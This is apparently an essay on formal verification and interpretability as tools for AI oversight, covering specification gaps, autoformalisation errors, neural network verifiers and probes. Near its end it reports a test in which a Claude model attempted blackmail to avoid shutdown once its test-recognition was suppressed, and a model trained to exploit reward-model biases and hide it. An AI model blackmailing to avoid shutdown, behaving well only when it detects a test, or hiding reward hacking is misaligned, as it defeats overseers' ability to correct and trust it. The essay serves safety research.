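Several mathematicians objected to how Alpöge released the proof, not to its correctness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their comments. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written a readable account first, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof does not answer the question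 "why?". These objections are good if the purpose of a proof is to explain, but much weaker if people only need to know whether the theorem is true, which is usually what an overseer wants from a proof that software is safe.

A rival claim shows that a proof is much harder to judge without a formal version. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo's manuscript is about 900 pages long and unfinished. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), criticised the announcement because Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society and so seemed to endorse the proof. Calegari also doubted Masullo's claim because of reports he had heard about earlier claims, though he warned readers to take those reports with "a massive grain of salt". Until experts have read the manuscript,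 they have little except reputations to judge it by. Alpöge's reputation may have helped his proof get attention, but it did not affect the checkers' results.

### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, uses a different standard from the Lean community. According to unwire.hk, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On 22 November, a day after the joint statement, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

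By early December, the institute had moved the hypothesis to its "Active problems" category, according to Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. (The article wrongly credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019.) The prize rules normally require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but the institute's board can accept a less strict form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the institute had not yet decided about the prize and that the rules predate the AI era, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*.

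Con-leche checked the proof in just over three minutes, but general acceptance depends partly on whether mathematicians understand the argument, which no checker can determine. The two-year wait would give people time to study the argument and to find any bug the proof had exploited.

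## Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Specialists had written Mathlib's short statement of the Riemann Hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge announced his proof. But most tasks in AI oversight need a new specification, and a correct proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

Suppose you want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and you require only that the output is in increasing order. This Lean program meets the requirement by always returning an empty list:

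```
def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. This is true of an empty list, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but even that can go wrong if someone forgets about repeats. Here is what three specifications accept when the input is 3, 1, 3:

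| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same numbers, repeats ignored | Ordered, each number as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1, 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3, 1, 3 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The last specification is right for numbers but may be too weak for other data. A program that sorts people by surname could meet it and still swap two people called Smith, which matters if the list was already sorted by first name.

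### Four gaps between a proof and its purpose

The empty list satisfies the statement but not the intention behind it. A statement can also look right but depend on a definition the reader does not expect. For example, a bank might require that the balance after a withdrawal is never below 0. If the programmer stores amounts as natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at 0, so 10 − 15 = 0. The requirement then holds for every withdrawal, including those that should be refused. *MathAtlas*, a benchmark of formalised mathematics, notes that earlier measures of faithfulness did not check whether definitions matched.

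A third gap is between the mathematical model and the real world. Java's standard binary search had a fault for nearly a decade. It found the middle of a range by adding the two ends, and for very long lists the sum was too large for the computer's number format. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) uses this as an example of a fault that tests miss and a specification catches. But a specification catches it only if it describes the computer's numbers. If it describes ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, the faulty program could be proved correct.

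The fourth gap is between a proof and its unproved inputs. In Koomullil's patent system, a machine-learning model scores how well each feature in a patent claim matches a product, and Lean checks the calculations based on these scores. In a simplified case with two equally important features and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, Lean can confirm that the average is 0.7. If the product lacks the second feature, the proof is still valid but the result is misleading. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures the user enters. His case study uses an invented patent claim, so it doesn't show how often the scores are wrong in practice.

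### How often AI models state the wrong theorem

Autoformalisation means using AI to translate ordinary language into a formal statement. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled in Lean and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

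Their own agent, which combined GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 passed the judges' test. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority found 54 of them wrong. At least 27% of the agent's compiling translations therefore stated the wrong theorem. Lean's error messages were part of the cause, because the agent used them to revise translations that did not compile, and a revision could change the meaning. This feedback produced most of the increase in compiling translations, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the judges' test.

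Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had written itself without tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations, but a further review classified only four of those as real errors. The true number is probably higher, because the review covered only rejected translations, and in human audits of other systems about 4% of accepted translations were wrong. At that rate, the newer models' accepted translations would contain about 16 more errors, though better models may well make fewer. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work.

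*From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) found more errors when it tested Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced complete proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were correct. One problem asked for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, but Aristotle proved only that a way exists. The post promotes a competing system, so its figures need an independent check. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial one. Their human reviewers found errors in only 6 of the 53 Aristotle translations that compiled, or about 11%, though on different problems.

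These errors can be hard to see even when someone is looking for them. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a translation of a competition problem about a sequence of positive numbers. In the problem, the upper limit of an expression is at least 1, but the model wrote that the expression converges to 1, which is false. The paper also notes that the translation omits the second half of the problem. It does not mention a misplaced bracket that turns (1 + b) ÷ a into 1 + (b ÷ a).

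Specifications for programs may be even harder to get right. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents Python programs and asked them to rewrite each one in Lean, state what it should do and prove that it does. Every file from Codex and Claude Code passed Lean's type checker, but their theorems scored only about 0.10 out of 1 for agreement with human-reviewed reference theorems, and no system scored above 0.156. The paper concludes that stating the theorem is a bottleneck "at least as severe as proof search". The scores may exaggerate the problem. A language model assigned them, and the agents never saw the reference theorems, so an agent could have stated a useful theorem that differed from the reference.

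Proof search has since become much less of a bottleneck. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in another programming benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark supplied the specifications, and the paper leaves open how well the method would work if people had to write the specifications themselves.

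### Whether OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

A formal statement can match the written question exactly and still miss what people wanted to know. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians want to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had answered the question. GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, De Moura said that members of the Lean community also checked the proof with programs they had built themselves.

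The Clay Mathematics Institute asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Space that repeats periodically | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite space | A smooth force may act | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Space that repeats periodically | A smooth force may act | Some flow breaks down |

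OpenAI's system proved C and D. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), its theorem shows that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that starts a fluid from rest and makes its speed grow without limit while its energy stays finite. This does not settle A or B. A and C could both be true, because A is about flows without a force and C allows one.

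Most experts had wanted to know what happens without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that OpenAI answered the Clay Institute's question but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without an external force. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach with a force, thinks including one makes complete sense because every known fluid is subject to one.

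Howlett's claim that the model "found and exploited a loophole" is misleading, because OpenAI's staff had given C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others. The case is still a warning for oversight, because the written problem had been public for 26 years, yet solving one of its easier versions counted as a full solution. A specification written for one task would get far less scrutiny, and rewarding an AI system for satisfying it would encourage the system to look for the easiest version.

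Mathematicians could recognise the gap because they understood the question, though few could follow the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but found it very hard to read. Lei and Ren began a readable account of the proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and completed it in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

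A formal statement would not have prevented this dispute. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains Lean versions of all four statements, and a tool such as Comparator can confirm that a proof matches one of them, but people have to decide which statement matters. The library *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* cannot be used even for this comparison on the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, because its versions of both are marked as incomplete and "not a valid target".

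### Faults in verified software

Verified programs tend to fail in ways their specifications don't cover. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte gives back the original. This theorem would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged, so the library needs other theorems to show that it follows the compression format.

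*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Claude ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests over about 19 hours, without being told that the code was verified. It found no memory faults in the verified code, which is an impressive result, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

| Fault | Where it was | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A false file size in an archive could make the program run out of memory and crash | The part of lean-zip that reads archives | Nobody had written a specification for this part |
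| A memory overflow | Lean's runtime | Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works |

An older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), found the same pattern in three verified systems in which several computers work together. It found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. According to a passage from the study quoted in Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, in the code connecting verified parts to the rest of the computer, and in auxiliary tools. The study found none in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of searching.

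MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain that a specification can promise too little or too much, and raise the question of whether it should guarantee that a request takes effect at most once. For example, if a customer's computer gets no reply to a withdrawal request, it may send it again. A specification that covers each request separately would allow the bank to deduct the money twice.

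### Ways to check a specification

The simplest remedy is for people to read the specification. This works best when the specification is short and uses familiar definitions, as the one for the Riemann Hypothesis did. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations. People also make mistakes when they write formal statements themselves. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) reports a reference formalisation that used the fraction n/(n + 2) where the original problem had part of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

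Two people can instead write the specification separately and have a program check a proof that their versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues searched for such proofs for 183 pairs of accepted translations and found them for 113. The translations in the other 70 pairs may differ in meaning, or the search may have stopped too early.

For theorems, equivalence can also be too easy to prove. "7 is prime" and "there are infinitely many primes" are logically equivalent because both are true. The test by Zhang and colleagues therefore required the proof of each statement to use the other. This makes an accidental match less likely, but a proof can use a statement without needing it.

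Equivalence is a stronger test for program specifications because the proof has to cover every possible input and output. No two of the three sorting specifications in the table are equivalent, since each accepts a different set of outputs for 3, 1, 3. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of test, requiring a model to write a specification equivalent to one it has not seen. Two equivalent specifications can still contain the same mistake. Someone who forgets about repeated numbers could easily write a second version that also ignores them.

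Another remedy is to test the specification on examples, including wrong ones. The first sorting specification is too weak if it accepts an empty list as the result of sorting 3, 1, 3. *Verina* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming in Lean, combines such tests with proofs to check that a specification accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones. In the conference version, *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 52.3% of the tasks. Testing takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but someone has to think of the wrong output first. It also helps little with a statement such as the Riemann Hypothesis, which has no inputs and outputs to try.

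A model can also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language for people to compare with the original request. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this second translation can hide errors made in the first. For example, a model might describe the specification that accepts empty lists as "the program sorts the list", because that is what such specifications usually mean. The method is safer if the translator has not seen the request, but the translator can still miss an unusual definition. It could reasonably translate Lean's subtraction as "the balance minus the withdrawal", which hides that the result can never be negative.

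### Specifications generated from an existing program

If a correct program already exists, a tool can generate the specification for a new version of it. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* used this method to translate all 1,276 statements of a programming textbook from Rocq into Lean. The tool, rocq-dove, works as follows:

1. It reads a Rocq statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
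2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation.
3. Another program converts the translation back into Rocq.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the result is equivalent to the original.
5. The tool checks the proof, its theorem and its assumptions.

Ordinary equivalence would be useless here too, because it would allow "True" as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" whenever the compiler is correct. Rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

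AI agents completed 1,237 translations without help. People spent about 15 hours on six very hard ones, after which the agents finished the remaining 33. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken a person about 2.75 years, but the 15 hours do not include the time spent building rocq-dove.

The main advantage is that people review the generator once and can then use it for any number of translations. Ashby described this kind of saving of effort with his thermostat. But one mistake in the generator could affect every translation. The method also reproduces any fault in the original program, since a translation that corrected the fault would not be equivalent, and it can't specify new behaviour. Theorem Labs argues that much software development consists of transforming existing features, which is plausible for translation and optimisation but less so for a system that does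 something nobody has built before.

### Whether AI help restarts the regress

AI models can write specifications, review them and look for gaps, but the overseer may then need someone to oversee the models. This concern is strong when a model simply approves a specification, because no kernel can check whether a statement matches what a person had in mind. A second model adds limited protection, since different models make similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and they warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation.

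The risk is greater if the same system writes both the specification and the proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, complains that language models sometimes replace a question with an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent.

The opposite answer is that AI help need not restart the regress if people can check what it produces. Suppose a model reports that a sorting specification is too weak because it allows the empty list as output. The overseer can see that the list meets the specification and is not what anyone wanted, so the model's honesty doesn't matter. A model can also prove that a long specification is equivalent to a shorter one. Once a kernel has checked the proof, people only have to read the shorter one.

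The second answer is right about objections and proofs, but the first is right about approvals. A report that nothing is wrong gives the overseer nothing to check, as with searches for kernel bugs. People can avoid the regress only for specifications they read and understand themselves, and some judgments have no specification at all. At about a dollar per proof, AI systems could easily produce more verified work than people have time to specify carefully.

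## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Checking an AI system's work requires a specification for every task. People can instead try to prove something once about the network itself. A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. A proof that a model never lies would save overseers from checking each answer for lies. But nobody knows how to state that property formally, and the networks that people can verify are much smaller than current language models.

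### Bounds on a small network

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This network has two inputs and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

Suppose that x1 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 anything from 0.1 to 0.2. Testing can't cover every such input, but a method called bound propagation can, because it calculates with whole ranges:

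| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| h2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| y | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The true range of y is 0.2 to 0.4. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. The calculated range is sound because it includes every possible output, but it is loose because it combines the lowest h1, which requires x1 to be 0.4, with the highest h2, which requires x1 to be 0.6. Static analysers that track ranges have the same weakness.

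This range is too loose to prove that y is always above 0.05. The verifier can tighten it by branching, which means dividing the problem into cases. If it splits the range of x1 at 0.5, each half gives a y between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves the property. Four parts give 0.15 to 0.45, so each doubling of the work halves the error. Splitting x2 instead would not tighten the range, so the verifier also needs a good way to choose which input to split.

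Verifiers can branch on ReLUs too. If x2 could be as high as 0.5, x1 − x2 could be negative and the second ReLU would have two cases. Either x1 is at least x2 and y = 2 × x2, or x1 is smaller and y = x1 + x2. Both formulas are easy to bound. But a network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Verifiers skip most combinations by discarding a whole group as soon as a rough bound is enough to decide it, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

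### Results from VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters (learned numbers, mostly weights) and the largest has 138 million.

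A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs, instead of only its range, and branches when the bounds are too loose. The results that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) published in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* show that it settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track. These are its results on five of the 2025 problem sets, including two from outside the main track:

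| Task of the network | Parameters | Properties proved | Properties disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classifying images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying images with transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

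When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a time limit of about two minutes for each.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers (the type of network behind language models), yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGGNet16 problem and left more than a third of the transformer problems open. Transformers use functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because some VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel change, and the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

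People can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers of this kind. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier had about 17 minutes for each image but still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000.

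### Wrong answers and rounding errors

As with SMT solvers, a verifier gives evidence for only one of its two answers. It must supply a counterexample when it reports that a property is false, but it supplies no evidence when it reports that a property is true. The organisers can therefore detect a wrong report of "true" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

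Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results in two ways. One accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when they ran the network again. The other allowed a difference of one millionth. The number of wrong answers in the main track depended heavily on this choice:

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
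| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

In all 433 additional errors, a tool wrongly reported that it had proved a property. Most came from SobolBox, which tests samples of inputs and whose developer describes its proofs as unsound.

The exact rule makes the other tools look better than they are. One set of 50 problems, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18, and both tools earned points for these proofs under the exact rule. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV still ranked first on that set under the exact rule. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the contradictions.

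The clean record of α,β-CROWN is encouraging, but other tools could expose a false proof only by finding a counterexample that α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool, had missed. The developers of α,β-CROWN also designed SoundnessBench, so its perfect score there is weaker evidence than a perfect score on an independent test would be.

Rounding is one reason counterexamples are hard to judge. Most verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that results therefore depend on the order of operations. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. In the 2025 competition, the same counterexample violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

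An adversary can exploit these differences. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about a network, and also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. Verifying the code that runs the network would account for rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the tools for this do not scale well to large networks. A precaution that takes less work is to prove a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, which requires knowing how large that error could be.

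The organisers changed the rules in 2026 so that a counterexample must meet the conditions on the input exactly. If the network's output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem without a penalty for either. This is fair to the competitors, but an overseer still doesn't know whether the network is safe on the computer that will run it.

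Claude Code, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, over two months under the direction of two people at Stony Brook University. Anyone who relies on vibecheck's proofs has to trust code written by an AI system. A certificate that a small program could check would remove this need, and Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such certificates as a longer-term goal.

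### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can save a verifier a lot of branching. In the small example, someone who notices that the network doubles x2 gets the exact range in one step, whereas splitting x1 into 64 parts still gives a slightly loose range. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of lists for which the network gives the right answer.

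The most direct way to prove a property is to run the network on every possible list, which gives an exact result. There are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, but more than 10^18 lists of ten.

A compact proof starts from an interpretation of the network's mechanism, such as "it attends most to the largest number in the list and copies that number to the output". In a simplified version, the proof then has to show that the larger of any two numbers gets enough extra attention and that the copying works. The attention check covers only the 2,016 pairs of different numbers from 0 to 63, however long the list is.

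*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If this program is sound, the bound holds even when the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful. An untrusted AI system could therefore supply the explanation, just as an untrusted solver can supply a certificate.

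The difficulty is that a shorter proof usually gives a looser bound:

| Method | Length of proof | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Very long | Exact |
| Use the interpretation and calculate the remaining errors in detail | Shorter | Fairly tight |
| Use the interpretation and assume the worst about the remaining errors | Shortest | Loose |

The remaining errors are the parts of the network's calculation that the interpretation does not explain. Gross and colleagues found that these errors often have no pattern that would summarise them, and that they compound. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained errors of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum would typically be about 1, but a short proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. If the right answer scores 5 more than the next-highest answer, the short proof cannot show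 that the network is almost always right, even though it is.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for guarantees about typical cases. That would probably make the method practical for larger networks, but it would give up the main advantage of a proof for oversight, because someone trying to make a network fail looks for atypical inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* also cites work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and uses the method to compare explanations. If two explanations of the same network give proofs of equal length, the one with the tighter bound is more faithful to the network. This test is more rigorous than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible. A loose bound is harder to interpret because the explanation may be wrong or may leave many small errors unexplained.

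The 2024 experiments tested a much simpler case than a language model. The transformers had no normalisation layers and none of the multilayer perceptron blocks that hold much of a language model's weights. Every input also had an obvious right answer, so accuracy was easy to define.

### What people can specify

The properties in VNN-COMP are all conditions on numbers:

| Kind of property | Example |
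|---|---|
| Stability | Small changes to an image do not change its class |
| Monotonicity | A larger input never gives a smaller estimate |
| Input-output rule | For certain sensor readings, the predicted life of an aircraft part is within an expected range |
| Physical limit | A plan for a power grid does not overload a line by more than a set amount |
| Safe control | A controller never moves a system from a safe state to an unsafe one |

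Even a proved property can be weaker than it sounds. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable.

The sentence classifiers in safeNLP come closest to the behaviour of a chatbot. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. safeNLP takes many rewordings of a question and draws the smallest box around their numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

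This proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. The proof also does not show that the chatbot tells the truth once the classifier has recognised the question. α,β-CROWN disproved 647 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, although some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

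Honesty is much harder to specify, because a statement is honest only if it matches what the speaker believes. A specification would need a formula that identifies a model's beliefs from its internal values, and nobody has one. Harmlessness depends on what people do with an answer, which happens outside the network. Researchers can specify substitutes, such as never producing a certain word, but a model could satisfy them and still lie or cause harm.

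Size is another obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025, which is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer in the ViT problems. Faster verifiers will narrow this gap, but they will not help prove honesty until someone can state it formally. For now, proofs are more realistic for small networks with a narrow job, such as a controller or a filter in front of a language model.

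## Whether trained interpretability instruments can be trusted tools

Nobody can yet prove that a language model is honest, but interpretability instruments may provide evidence. They analyze a network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. For example, an instrument might give an answer a high score for deception even though the text looks innocent.

Some instruments are fixed calculations, but most contain something trained. An overseer who relies on a trained instrument may be relying on one more trained disposition, which would continue the regress instead of ending it. How serious this is depends on what the training determines:

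| Instrument | What training determines | Where labels come from | What people can inspect | Do trained dispositions return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and activation patching | Nothing | No labels needed | The whole calculation | No |
| Linear probe | One weight for each activation, and a constant | People or language models label examples | The arithmetic, but not what the weights detect | Only as a tendency to score some inputs too high or too low |
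| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of features | None for training, but language models usually name the features | The texts that activate each feature | Yes, in the names |
| Language model that describes activations | How the model answers questions | Existing datasets, generated conversations and ordinary text | The answer, but not how the model reached it | Yes |

### Gradients and activation patching

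A gradient measures how much an output changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly. The small network in the previous section has two positive inputs. Its output is 2 × x2 when x1 is larger than x2, and x1 + x2 when x1 is smaller. It has these gradients:

| Inputs | Gradient for x1 | Gradient for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 larger than x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 smaller than x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two cases | 0.5 | 1.5 |

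Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same figures. But a gradient describes the network only near one input, and an average over many inputs may not be exact for any of them.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used averaged gradients to read Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company summarised on 6 July 2026 in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, takes the activations h at one layer of the model and calculates:

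scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

J contains the average gradients of the model's final activations with respect to h, over 1,000 prompts. "Norm" rescales the result. W is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for each token (a word or part of a word), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model produce, immediately or later. The method needs no labels or new training.

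Activation patching can test such a reading by replacing part of the activations and checking whether the output changes. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens listed "Soccer" just before the model answered. They then swapped the "Soccer" part of the activations for the "Rugby" part, and the model answered "Rugby". This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model used the information. However, patching can create activations that no ordinary input would produce, so its results may not always apply to normal use.

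The lens can also reveal things that are missing from a model's answer. In one test scenario, an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed 28 words and word fragments about tests and fiction in its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which the original result of 0 could not show. In 71% of the original runs, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so the lens was not the only evidence of this recognition.

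Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had trained for a 2025 auditing study. It was trained to believe that the systems that score its answers have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it learned to exploit these biases and hide this from users. Teams with different levels of access then tried to discover its objective. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a similar model without the objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat", and work out what they meant.

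Finding nothing suspicious with the lens is much less informative. The lens describes only a part of the activations that accounts for at most 10% of their variance. It can miss a plan that has no one-word name, or a behaviour so well practised that it is automatic. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns activations into a probability. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the usual formula:

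P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant that the probe adds to the weighted total. The function σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and b is 0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of about 73%. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

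To train a probe, researchers label a set of examples as deceptive or honest and then choose w and b to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

log(1 + e^(−y × s))

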